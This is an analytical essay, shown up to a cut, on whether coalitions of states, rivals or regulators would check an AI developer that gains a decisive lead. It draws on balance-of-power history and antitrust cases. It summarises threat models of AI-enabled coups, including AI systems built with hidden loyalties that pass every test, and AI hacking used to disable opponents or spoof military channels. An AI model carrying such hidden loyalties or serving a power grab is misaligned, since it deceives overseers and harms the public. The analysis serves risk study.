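# Counter-coalitions and balancing against an AI developer whose power is rising fast

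## The claim that others would stop a fast-rising AI developer

A counter-coalition is a group of actors that combine to check one stronger or faster-rising actor, as European states did several times against Napoleon. Some people expect that if one AI developer gained a technical lead large enough for its leaders to turn into political power, governments, competing firms, the company's own staff and the public would organise against it and stop it.

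That expectation is a reply to a specific worry, so the worry has to come first.

### How a few people could end up with the strongest AI

The fullest statement of it is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. It describes three dangers. Leaders could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build AI systems that pass every test but have hidden loyalties, and later serve whoever planted them. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategic planning. Exclusive access matters most here because it can be dangerous even if no army or ministry has installed the AI.

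Insiders are the few people at an AI developer, usually executives or senior staff, who control or can use its strongest unreleased models.

Access could become so narrow partly because few developers can afford to compete. The cost of building a leading model was rising about 2.5-fold a year when Forethought wrote its report, and one estimate it cites put the largest training run above a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Governments might also merge the remaining projects into one for security reasons. The biggest factor is that AI may come to do AI research itself, which could let the first company to reach that point pull far ahead of the others. Davidson put a 40% chance on better software alone delivering three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over the research completely. A competitor four months behind would then trail by roughly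 the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Other researchers dispute both the speed and how long such leads would last. According to the report, though, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so poorer groups can often match a frontier model one or two years later.

A lead gives a developer exclusive access only if it keeps its best models to itself. Companies routinely do this for a while. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Companies could delay releasing the most dangerous abilities indefinitely, for the legitimate reason that they don't want to sell a powerful hacking tool to just anyone. This caution widens the gap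 between the company and everyone else.

Access could then narrow further inside the company. In April 2025 many employees could use their employer's best model, often in a version with few safeguards. Forethought expects security rules to shut out most staff, while a chief executive could demand an exemption. It also expects AI systems to replace the researchers who needed access for their work. In the extreme case, one person would direct millions of AI workers and might hide how capable they are.

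By late 2026, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more powerful than anything on sale, according to more than two dozen sources in Mills' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house permanently. A few months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, though its improvement over its predecessor was smaller than the previous jump (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Companies can also restrict the abilities of models they do sell. Anthropic's public Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos, but many risky requests about hacking or biology go to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

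None of this reporting shows a clique in sole control. Anthropic said Model 2 was heavily used within the company, which suggests that many employees could work with it. The 2026 evidence therefore supports the part of the argument about companies and outsiders, but the part about executives and their own colleagues is still a forecast.

Forethought grants that if everyone had these abilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. To bring that condition about, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that no model may help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. The reply discussed here is instead that a gap in abilities may open, but other people will deal with whoever is ahead.

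### What counts as balancing

The reply borrows its terms from international relations, where scholars start from anarchy, meaning that no government stands above the states. *Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2024), an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, gives the standard reasoning: no state can rely on the goodwill of the others, so each must protect itself, and when one grows strong enough to dominate, the rest balance against it.

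Balancing means acting to check an actor that might come to dominate. A state can build up its own strength by putting money, technology and people into its armed forces (internal balancing), or combine with others, mainly through alliances (external balancing). With AI, a government that pays for its own frontier model because it fears a foreign one is balancing internally, and two governments that pool their chips for the same reason are balancing externally. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist behind much of this literature, also counted imitation as internal balancing: weaker states copy the leader's weapons and institutions to keep up. Imitation depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology to others through sale, copying, leaks, spying or independent discovery, and a developer that keeps its models secret restricts that spread.

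The strong form of the theory holds that one state never comes to dominate a system of many, because the other leading states fear domination and act to prevent it. McCallion presents modern European history as confirmation. In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth look outside modern Europe and disagree with the strong form.

Even believers in the theory accept that many states don't balance. Some bandwagon, which means siding with the rising actor for safety or a share of the gains. Others pass the buck, leaving another state to check it. Either choice can be sensible for the state that makes it. When a would-be conqueror fails, all the states it would have conquered benefit, even those that didn't help resist, so each has a reason to let the others do the fighting. A distant state can wait for the conqueror's neighbours to act, and a very weak one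 adds so little to the resistance that it may as well make terms. The rising power can encourage both responses by offering potential opponents separate deals. With AI, a cloud company might side with the leading developer because renting it chips is very profitable, while a small country might assume that the US government will handle the problem.

In the early 2000s no alliance had formed against the United States, although it was by far the strongest state and balance-of-power theory seemed to predict one. Several scholars answered that other powers were engaged in "soft balancing", meaning milder, joint efforts to rein in American unilateralism. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected that this behaviour was "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". Kaufman and colleagues report this as a complaint about concept stretching, in which the theory's defenders found little of the balancing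 it predicted and broadened the term "balancing" to cover what they did find.

It is also easy to count too much as balancing when the subject is AI companies, which constantly attract lawsuits, open letters and angry hearings. If all of that counts, balancing always happens, and we can't learn from its occurrence whether it would stop anyone. Kaufman and colleagues use a stricter test, under which a state balances only if it aims to check the actor that might dominate the whole system. The test carries over well to AI. A legislature meets it by limiting how far a company's internal models may get ahead of its public ones so that no company can dominate, while an author who sues over copyright does not. To succeed, the opposition also needs enough weight to offset the leader's.

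In the extreme case, the opposition has to prevent a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Once somebody has one, balancing is too late by definition. But insiders could do terrible damage well short of that point. The coups that Forethought describes require only enough power to take over one country, and small forces have managed that before. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. An opposition that would reliably prevent world domination might still act too late to save a particular government.

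### Three kinds of opposition

Balancing is a word made for states. When people apply it to a company, they run together three situations that work quite differently.

One kind of opposition is between equals with no authority above them. Foreign governments would be in this position if a developer's home state backed the company or fell under its influence. They could arm themselves, form alliances, withhold supplies, sabotage data centres or threaten war. Nobody could compel them to cooperate or punish those that dropped out, so the difficulty is forming a coalition and keeping it together.

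A government acting on a company under its own law has a much easier task in principle. It needs no allies, it has courts, police and the power to seize property, and the company has no army. The difficulty is in deciding to act. The main danger is capture, in which the company gains influence over the body meant to check it. A government may also come to depend on the company's models for its own defence. In the worst case, the people who should do the checking are among the insiders who need to be checked. Forethought thinks these insiders could include senior officials or the head of state.

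Opposition can also come from within an organisation. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, and engineers can refuse an instruction or tell a journalist about it. They have this power because leaders need them. Forethought points out that this need has constrained even dictators, who rely on soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government. AI threatens this form of opposition more directly than any other, because a leader with enough obedient AI workers no longer needs the humans.

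Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. We can infer very little from Napoleon's defeat about whether the US Department of Justice would sue an AI company, or from a successful lawsuit about whether China and Europe would cooperate against an American AI company.

Competing companies are each other's equals, but a government has authority over all of them. Suppose the second-place developer persuades a competition authority to bring an antitrust suit against the leader. This resembles a counter-coalition, since the competitor hands over documents, pays lobbyists and perhaps testifies. But only a court order could break up the leading company, and the order binds because the state will enforce it. The competitor cannot compel anything itself. If it instead agreed with other trailing developers to act together against the leader, it might be sued, because competition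 law also restricts agreements between competitors.

One can sort such cases by whose power would force the developer to change course. In the antitrust suit that power is the government's, so the case is one of a state acting under its law, with a competitor as informant. The suit shows that competitors notice a leader and complain, but not that they could restrain the leader themselves. It also has the usual weaknesses of government action, such as slow courts. And the competitor may simply want to take the lead itself. Kaufman and colleagues note that efforts to balance an old hegemon can clear the way for a new one.

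The test gives a less clear answer when the suit comes from abroad. European regulators have authority over what an American developer sells in Europe, but not over a model that runs in a Texas data centre and is never for sale. If they push the company hard and the US government takes its side, the case becomes a dispute between equals rather than law enforcement. Kaufman and colleagues address a similar problem in ancient history, where even Rome dominated its neighbours without ruling all of them. They treat hierarchy as a matter of degree. That seems right here too, because legal authority over a developer can be complete, partial or nominal, and it can change during the dispute.

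### The argument in six premises

For the claim to hold, six things must be true:

1. Others notice the rise.
2. They see it as a threat.
3. Those able to stop it want to.
4. Enough of them act together, or one of them is strong enough alone.
5. They act in time.
6. Their means still work when they use them.

Someone can think every step of an argument like this is very likely and still have little reason to be confident in the conclusion. If each of the six premises has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The 90% figure is made up, but the point doesn't depend on it.

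On the other side, the developer has more than one possible opponent. If a home government and a group of foreign states each had an independent 53% chance of stopping the developer, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 78%. Their chances would not be fully independent, though, because a developer that hides its progress well hides it from everyone at once. Much of the disagreement about the claim is over whether the insiders face many separate obstacles or whether a single failure could remove most of them together.

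The strong version of the claim is that opposition will form by itself, as it supposedly always has. A weaker version is that it will form if people prepare for it, and people who worry about such a developer partly agree. Forethought hopes that a broad consensus, reached early, would let powerful actors "keep each other in check", and recommends that developers share their capabilities with several independent parties so that somebody can do so. Evidence that nobody would act unprompted counts against only the strong version.

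The evidence on the first premise concerns what outsiders can learn about a company's internal models. In 2025, Forethought wrote that no rule required developers to disclose what those models can do. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used only by their own employees (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Publishing a framework still falls short of listing the models' abilities. Other relevant evidence includes leaks and the history of large projects that governments tried to keep secret.

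People can notice a rise in power without being alarmed by it. Kaufman and colleagues list uncertainty about who the threat is, and how serious it is, among the reasons states fail to balance. Often several actors could be the threat. An American official who fears a Chinese developer may be glad that an American one is ahead. The useful evidence for the second premise is therefore what decision-makers believed at the time, as shown by archives for past cases and by speeches, votes and opinion polls for AI.

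The third is about interests, and it requires finding out who holds shares in the developer, sells to it, taxes it or relies on its products. Employees with stock options should be included as well as ministers.

Formal models of collective action and counts of how often threatened states combined are both relevant to the fourth premise. The second half of that premise deserves as much attention as the first. Most of the literature on balancing concerns coalitions, but a home government can be strong enough to stop the developer alone, and then the outcome does not depend on allies holding together.

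The fifth premise compares response time with the time the insiders need to turn their lead into power that others can't undo. Response time is the time from the start of a power shift until opposition to it takes effect, and it consists of noticing, agreeing and acting. Histories of wars and antitrust cases give figures for response time, but there are only forecasts of how long the insiders would need. These forecasts often start from the clock-time lead, which is how long the next actor would need to reach the leader's current position. A clock-time lead of six months is a minor inconvenience to others when progress is slow and possibly a disaster when it is fast. Opponents can gain time through preventive action, which is action against an actor before its growing power takes effect, but they then have to persuade people to make real sacrifices based on a prediction.

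Whether opponents could still stop a developer is partly a technical question about what it still needs from other people. A strike hurts a company that needs its workers, and cutting off chips hurts one that needs more chips. Forethought thinks a developer could come to need little from others. AI workers could replace strikers, and superior hacking could disable opponents' weapons or fill military channels with messages that a coup has already succeeded, so that officers who might have resisted stay in their barracks.

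## How often states have united against a rising power

The claim that opposition will form by itself rests on the belief that states have nearly always united against any state that came close to dominating the rest. Political scientists have checked this belief against five centuries of European history and several much older systems of states. It holds fairly well on the European continent, at least where one state was already very strong, and much less well elsewhere.

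### Armies and navies

In a 2005 article, Jack Levy and William Thompson tested whether Europe's great powers, the few states strong enough to shape the politics of the whole continent, allied against the strongest land power among them between 1495 and 1999. They measured strength as a state's share of all military capabilities in the system. According to *The Preemptive Paradox* (2017), Treistman's dissertation on how great powers respond to newcomers, such alliances became more likely once one state held at least a third of the total, but not at lower shares. The political scientist Richard Rosecrance set a higher threshold, at half of the system's resources.

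Matching a leader takes a much broader coalition when it holds half of the total strength than when it holds a third. If the leader's share is *s*, the other states together hold 1 − *s*, and a coalition needs a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) of their strength to match the leader. At one third, it needs half of the others' strength, and at 40% it needs two thirds. If opponents wait until the leader reaches 50%, they need all of it, so they fall short if even one state stays neutral.

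Both thresholds are also based only on a state's strength, regardless of how quickly it rose. A state that tripled its share from 8% to 24% in a decade would still be below a third, so the European result gives no reason to expect a coalition against it. This is a problem for the claim about AI, which assumes that the speed of the rise will alarm people.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared coalitions in Europe with coalitions in the global maritime system, where the leading state's power comes from ships and trade. The Netherlands led that system in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States more recently. Coalitions against a would-be dominant state were frequent in Europe and much rarer in the maritime system. There, the more power the leader had, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. Great powers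 also allied with the maritime leader more often than against it.

The explanation is that an army can invade and occupy a country, depose its leaders and impose a new political system, while a navy can do little of this to another great power. Sea powers mostly wanted markets, and they could trade with France or Russia without governing them. Other states might resent the terms of trade, but Levy and Thompson argue that such resentment is minor next to the fear of invasion. The leading sea power also gave its allies help against the nearest land power, the benefits of trade, and sometimes a share of the spoils of war.

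This evidence has limits. Great powers often allied with Britain because they feared France, so some of their apparent tolerance of a sea power may have been fear of a land power. A count of alliances also leaves out states that balanced by building their own fleets. And the test covers only great powers, so it excludes places like India, which Britain conquered and whose people had little reason to think sea power was harmless.

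Sea powers could also provoke a league by interfering with other countries' trade. In 1780, while Britain was at war with several enemies, the Dutch, Swedes, Danes and Russians organised armed convoys to protect their merchant ships from the British navy. They kept selling naval stores to Britain's enemies, and the British then had to fight well-equipped Dutch, Spanish and French fleets, according to the maritime security centre CIMSEC. When a Northern League formed again while William Pitt was Britain's prime minister, its members planned to keep 10 to 15 large warships cruising in the North Sea. Pitt remembered what had happened to the government that let the first league succeed, and Britain moved to break up the second. Both leagues had a much narrower aim than ending Britain's lead at sea, since their members wanted to go on trading.

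Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, warned that their findings on Europe and the global system probably don't generalise to other systems either, since both have had distinctive arrangements over the past five centuries.

### Outside modern Europe

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe and then tested it mostly on modern Europe. Kaufman and colleagues point out that such tests can refute the theory, or confirm it for Europe, but can't show that it works anywhere else. They therefore assembled eight case studies from other times and places, which they also presented in the journal article *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007). The cases begin with Assyria in about 900 BCE and end with East Asia in 1900 CE. The others cover the Greek cities and Persia, the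 rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, and the state systems of the Americas.

The project tested the theory's predictions about both outcomes and behaviour. The theory predicts that power will normally stay divided among several strong states. It also predicts that threatened states will ally, arm themselves and imitate the leader, which could be true even if something else overwhelmed their efforts. The outcomes repeatedly contradicted the theory, with one state gaining hegemony, which Kaufman and colleagues define as effective control over other states' foreign policy.

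One exception was Persia's failure to conquer Greece. In his case study, Richard Little found that the sea between the two was an important barrier. But a natural barrier may also help a later conqueror. The Romans went on to use the whole Mediterranean as a communications route.

Two of the conditions that favoured empires could apply in some form to AI. First, empires grew when their rulers found better ways to administer them. A ruler who could move messages and officials faster could hold more territory, and a new administrative technique could change a whole system quickly. AI that does the work of officials would be such a technique. Second, hegemony was easier to reach when power was cumulative, meaning that each conquest supplied resources for the next. A developer whose models speed up its own research would have a similar advantage, because each model would help it build the next.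 We can't infer from the ancient cases how strong either effect would be.

Even Europe's record may owe less to coalitions than it seems. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that the European balance survived because new powers kept entering from its edges, above all Russia and the United States. If Dehio was right, Europe's threatened states sometimes needed a powerful outsider to save them, and a system with no such outsider left would be more fragile.

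The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and gave his conclusions in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009). He thought the strong versions of the theory could not survive the evidence. A weak version might, but only if its supporters stopped assuming that pressure on states to balance would produce a balance of power. Applied to AI, the weak version would suggest that somebody will resist a dominant developer, but it would give little reason to expect them to win.

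### Why threatened states fail to combine

Buck-passing is the most familiar obstacle. Kaufman and colleagues explain it using the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 account of why groups provide too little of anything that benefits members whether or not they contribute.

Suppose ten states each value their independence at 100, and a state would lose 8 by joining the resistance. One small state's army would raise the chance of victory by five percentage points. That state would gain 5 and lose 8 by joining, so it stays out, although its help would be worth 50 to the ten states together. A large state whose army adds 20 points would gain 20, so it would join even if it lost twice as much as the small state. This is why theorists expect balancing mainly from strong states and from the rising power's neighbours, which have the most to lose and the shortest distance to send an army.

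This calculation can also favour the coalition, because a state that has to pick a side under uncertainty may want to join the strongest coalition available. One that already looks likely to win can therefore attract members that would have stayed out of a weaker one. This suggests that coalitions may be hard to start but fairly easy to enlarge, so it matters whether anyone is able and willing to go first.

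A state that is ready to bear the burden of opposing another power still has to decide which one to oppose, and it may choose wrongly. Treistman argues that established powers usually worry more about each other than about a newcomer, because an established rival can hurt them now. Britain fought in the Seven Years' War (1756–1763) mainly to hold back France and was much less concerned about the rise of Prussia.

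Local quarrels also hinder balancing. A threat weakens with distance, so a state may sensibly ally with a strong distant power against a somewhat weaker neighbor, and then find that it has removed the distant power's most serious opponent. States that share an enemy can also remain rivals, and *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Zeigler 2019) treats such rivalry as a normal feature of alliances. Allies have to guard against one another, which leaves them fewer resources to use against the enemy.

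The rising power can exploit all of this. It can offer one opponent territory, promise to leave another alone, and threaten a third. Schweller (1994) called accepting such an offer of territory *Bandwagoning for Profit*. Victoria Hui, the political scientist who wrote the chapter on ancient China for Kaufman and colleagues, emphasises that rulers used the same methods inside enemy states, bribing officials and setting factions against each other. These tactics work best when resistance is most urgent, because a state close to dominance can offer the most to those who give in and do the most harm to those who don't.

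States that can't find allies may try to catch up on their own, but new armies need taxes, and new institutions take power away from people who have it. Those people resist the reforms, and the state falls further behind. Even when states do find allies, five armies of 50,000 are weaker than one army of 250,000, because they answer to five governments and any of those governments can leave the alliance.

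### The coalitions against Napoleon

The wars against France between 1792 and 1815 are the standard example of balancing, and every one of these problems appears in them.

The coalitions against France began before Napoleon took power. Prussia and Austria were already fighting revolutionary France when it moved to open the river Scheldt to commerce, in breach of earlier treaties, and to "liberate" Holland. Britain responded by assembling a coalition that also included Holland, Spain, Portugal, Naples and Hesse. The first coalitions lost, so more were needed, and Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, counts five under British leadership from 1793 to 1815.

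France tended to defeat the coalitions against it by beating their members one or two at a time. Prussia and Spain made peace with France in 1795, and Spain became its ally the following year. In 1805 Austria and Russia went to war with France while Prussia stayed neutral. Several south German states joined Napoleon, and the rulers of Bavaria and Württemberg gained land and became kings. Napoleon defeated the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz that December. Prussia accepted Hanover from him, quarrelled with him, went to war in 1806 and lost its main army within weeks. Russia made peace in 1807 and joined his blockade of British trade. Austria fought France again in 1809 and lost. By 1812 both Austria and Prussia were sending troops to help Napoleon invade Russia.

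Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 destroyed most of his army. Prussia changed sides early in 1813 and Austria followed in August, so Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria were finally all fighting him at once. He abdicated in 1814, then returned to power in 1815 and lost at Waterloo.

Scholars disagree about whether this history supports the theory. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued in 1996 that most of it doesn't. They considered the conditions ideal for balancing, because France's opponents had far greater resources, the danger was unmistakable and military technology favoured the defender. Yet they found that from 1798 until Napoleon's defeat in Russia, states appeased France, hid from it or joined it, but did not really balance against it.

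Whiteneck replies that 1792 to 1815 was a single struggle, and that starting in 1798 leaves out the first coalition. On this reading, states joined France because it had threatened or defeated them, and seldom by choice. France's opponents were also weaker in the field than their combined resources suggested. France had a single command, short lines of communication and mass conscription, while its opponents had to overcome old territorial disputes, such as the one between Russia and Prussia. Britain attracted allies with money and trade, and didn't threaten their territory.

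Whiteneck's explanation fits Austria and Prussia in 1812, since both had lost wars to Napoleon. It fits Bavaria less well, and it hardly fits Prussia in 1805, because Napoleon had not yet beaten Prussia when it stayed out of the coalition. But the motive may not matter much to whether coalitions stop dominant powers, because a state that submits after a defeat supplies soldiers to the conqueror just as a willing ally does.

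The coalition eventually won, which counts in favour of the claim, but it needed more than twenty years and an enormous mistake by Napoleon. It also needed Britain, which Napoleon could neither invade nor bankrupt, so it could pay for a new coalition each time the last one collapsed. If this applies to AI at all, it suggests looking for an opponent that the developer can't coerce or buy, because that opponent could survive early failures and try again.

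### The rises that nobody opposed

Napoleon is famous partly because so many states fought him, but other powers rose with little opposition. The United States came to dominate its region without facing a balancing coalition, and according to Treistman, the existing great powers did not resist at all. Britain and France let Prussia become a great power in the mid-eighteenth century, and England even helped Japan modernise its economy and armed forces in the late nineteenth.

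The record is mixed. Some established powers did try to stop newcomers: Austria fought Prussian expansion, Charles XII of Sweden tried to stop the rise of Russia, and Russia later acted against both Prussia and Japan. But Treistman finds that, in general, great powers rarely take early action against a rising state, because it doesn't yet threaten them much. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping that others would stop an AI developer early, because the easiest opportunities to restrain a newcomer have passed by the time it is strong enough to frighten people.

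Unopposed rises also distort our sense of how often balancing works, because they get less attention. Historians write many books about Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, who all faced large coalitions and lost, but few people write about the lack of a coalition against the United States in the 1890s. Treistman quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Meiser, who studied the American case and called finding and explaining such non-events "challenging, and in some cases quixotic".

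To see how the distortion works, suppose, again with invented numbers, that twenty states might have come to dominate their neighbours. Eight met a coalition, and six of those failed. Twelve met none, and two of those failed for other reasons, such as a civil war. Someone who studies only the eight failures will find a coalition in six of them, or 75%, and may conclude that coalitions are a dependable safeguard. But coalitions stopped only six of the twenty states, or 30%. The claim about AI depends on this second figure, the chance that a rising power will face a coalition and lose, rather than on the first, which is the chance that a rising power that failed had faced one.

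The record may also be biased in the other direction, making balancing look weaker than it was. Some rulers may never have tried to dominate their neighbours because they expected a coalition to form against them. Such cases would have left no war or alliance to count, and nobody knows how many there were.

Levy and Thompson examined how coalitions varied with the strength of the leading state, so they counted the times when nobody balanced as well as the famous wars. Kaufman and colleagues looked beyond the region that had inspired the theory. Both approaches made balancing look less dependable, as one would expect if the popular impression of it came from a biased selection of cases.

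### Is an AI developer more like a land power or a sea power?

None of these scholars was writing about AI companies, so any comparison with an AI developer is an inference. The comparison also applies only to foreign states and others that have no authority over the developer.

In its ordinary business, a leading AI developer resembles a sea power. It takes no territory and makes money by selling access to something other people want. Its customers may resent the price or worry about depending on it, but they are better off with the service than without it. If the resemblance holds, we should expect few coalitions against the developer. As its lead grew, more governments and companies might seek deals with it, just as great powers allied with Britain. Some would do so because they feared someone else. A country worried about China would have a reason to side with an American developer, as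 would a country worried about the United States to side with a Chinese one.

This tolerance depends on the developer continuing to sell. The northern neutrals armed their convoys when Britain interfered with their trade, and customers might likewise turn against a developer that kept its best models for itself while rivals with close ties to the company pulled ahead of them. The leading companies were already holding back stronger models in 2026. However, customers may not know what a developer is withholding, whereas neutral states could see at once when the British navy stopped their ships.

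The insiders in Forethought's coup scenarios would be much more like a land power. They would remove a government and take its place, which is what Levy and Thompson think makes large armies frightening. But a state that wants a large army has to recruit and equip it, and its neighbours can usually see this happening. A developer could use the same data centres and models first to sell a service and then to help its leaders seize power, so other countries might treat it as a useful trading partner until very late.

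Governments might also become frightened much sooner. They balance against an actor because of what they think it could do to them, and they can feel threatened without seeing soldiers. If a defence ministry believed that a foreign developer's models could switch off its air defences, it would have about as much reason to look for allies as if an army had gathered at the border.

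## How long it took to curb powerful companies

A government needs no allies to restrain a company subject to its laws, but it can still be slow to act. Governments have taken anywhere from ten weeks to most of a century to curb powerful companies.

Five cases show how much the time taken to curb a powerful company has varied. Each has four key dates: when the company's dominance or its plan became visible, when organised opposition began, when the first binding limit came, and when the company's power ended or came under control. Some of these dates are debatable, and for one company, Ant Group, the choice of starting date changes the result.

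### The East India Company

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading business with a royal charter. In 1765 it won the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which plainly made it a government as well. The management writer Gautam Mukunda writes in his Star column, *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, that the company minted coins, ran courts and had an army of some 260,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's own. When famine came in 1769, the company raised taxes, and at least a million people had died by the time the famine ended the next year.

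The British government first responded by taking a share of the East India Company's revenues. Under a 1767 deal, the company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, so ministers had a reason to want its revenues to continue. Many members of Parliament had private reasons too. According to Mukunda, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons in the 1770s held the company's stock or were paid by it.

Serious opposition began in 1772, when two Commons committees investigated the East India Company. The company was close to bankruptcy by then and needed a government loan, so ministers could set terms. Parliament passed the Regulating Act in June 1773, which put a governor-general over the company's Indian territories and provided for a royal court in Calcutta. The Act didn't solve the problem, so in 1784 Parliament created a Board of Control of up to six privy counsellors to supervise how the company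 governed.

The company went on conquering India after 1784, even though ministers could now overrule its directors. It fought wars against Mysore until 1799, the Marathas until 1819 and the Sikhs until 1849, and Parliament kept renewing its charter. The ministers' new power arguably contained the company, and Britons had little to fear from it, but Britain ended company rule only after the Indian rebellion of 1857. The Crown took over on 1 November 1858, 93 years after the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

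Distance explains some of the delay in curbing the East India Company. Letters between London and Calcutta could take six months, so ministers learned late what the company had done, and their orders also arrived late. But distance can't explain most of the delay, because Parliament had known the main facts since the 1770s.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller set up Standard Oil in 1870 and soon controlled Cleveland's refineries, which gave him a third of US refining. By 1878 the company controlled about 90% of the nation's petroleum, according to American Heritage. In 1882 Rockefeller organised his holdings as a trust, which let a small group run companies in many states from one office. Its members kept the agreement secret until a New York legislative inquiry exposed it in 1888.

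According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Standard Oil faced 33 complaints in one state after another between 1880 and 1911, beginning with Ohio. But each state could act only against the part of the business inside its borders. When Ohio's supreme court dissolved the trust in 1892, Rockefeller carried on from New York, according to SlashGear's *What Happened To Standard Oil, The Once-Largest Oil Company In The World*.

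Congress had already passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, partly because of Standard Oil, but for years the Act did the company little harm. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)* explains that courts held that strikes and boycotts restrained trade, so the government first used the Act against labour unions and rarely against industrial monopolies. A new law meant to restrain AI developers could likewise be enforced against someone else.

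The journalist Ida Tarbell's damning history of Standard Oil and an investigation by the federal Industrial Commission helped prompt the federal government to act against the company. Competitors were involved in both. Tarbell's brother William worked for Pure Oil, one of Standard's rivals, and his boss was a leading witness before the commission. The Cato Institute, a critic of antitrust law, has a reason to emphasize this connection, but the competitors' self-interest doesn't make their evidence false.

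The Justice Department sued Standard Oil of New Jersey, 70 of its companies and its most important officials in 1906. After a 15-month trial the court ordered the company dissolved, and the Supreme Court upheld the order on 15 May 1911, according to the ABA Journal. Standard became 34 companies. By then new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had brought in competitors, and Standard's share of refining had fallen to about two thirds, so competition as well as the courts curbed its power.

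The break-up also did little harm to Rockefeller, the man in charge. He kept his shares in the successor companies and was worth $1.5 billion when he died in 1937.

### Google search

Google handled 80% of US search queries in 2009 and nearly 90% by 2020, when second-place Microsoft Bing handled 6%. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

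Competitors again organised early, this time against Google. Microsoft, Expedia and Yelp belonged to a coalition called FairSearch, and senators also asked for an investigation, according to PhocusWire's *Google reaches a truce with US regulators on antitrust probe*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation in 2011. Its staff concluded in August 2012 that Google's agreements with websites that carried its search results and ads were illegal, partly because they denied competitors the scale they needed (FTC, 2012). All five commissioners still voted to close the case. Google made some concessions, including limits on its use of other sites' reviews, but they fell short of the binding decree that such cases usually require, according to Consumer Watchdog.

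The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion for these contracts in 2021. Most people never change the default, so Google received most of the queries, and data from those queries improved its results and made its advertising more profitable. It could then outbid its rivals for the next round of contracts. Google also destroyed internal messages for several years after it had a legal duty to keep them.

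Google's antitrust trial began in September 2023, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* describes the remedies ordered in September 2025. Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts, and default deals can't last more than a year. It must share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results and ads while they build their own systems. Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025.

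Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the government has not appealed that decision. He also let Google keep paying for default placement. He acknowledged that phone makers and browser companies would be inclined to stay with Google because it can pay more, but he worried that banning the payments would hurt them. Apple received about $20 billion from Google in 2022. Like the members of Parliament who owned East India stock, these companies stood to lose money if the dominant company lost its position.

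Much of the judgment has yet to take effect. The data-sharing duties start only after a technical committee sets standards, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order*. In August 2026 the two sides were still discussing how to protect the committee's staff from legal claims (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). A court refused in May to pause the duties, but Google may ask again once a competitor is lined up to use the data (Perlman, 2026, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*). Google has appealed to have the verdict thrown out, and the government has appealed to get a ban on the default payments. Both asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

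Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google has kept its power. In September 2026 another judge declined to break up Google's advertising business, although she too had found that the company broke the law. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side, so the disappointment is unsurprising. But the wider record is also poor. US enforcers have now failed in all three attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The data-sharing order could still matter a good deal, but nobody can tell until competitors have used it for a while.

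### Libra and Ant Group

Facebook announced a digital currency called Libra on 18 June 2019 and hoped to launch it within a year. An association in Switzerland would issue the coins and back them with a basket of national currencies. Pistor (2021) took this design to mean that Libra's creators wanted independence from governments.

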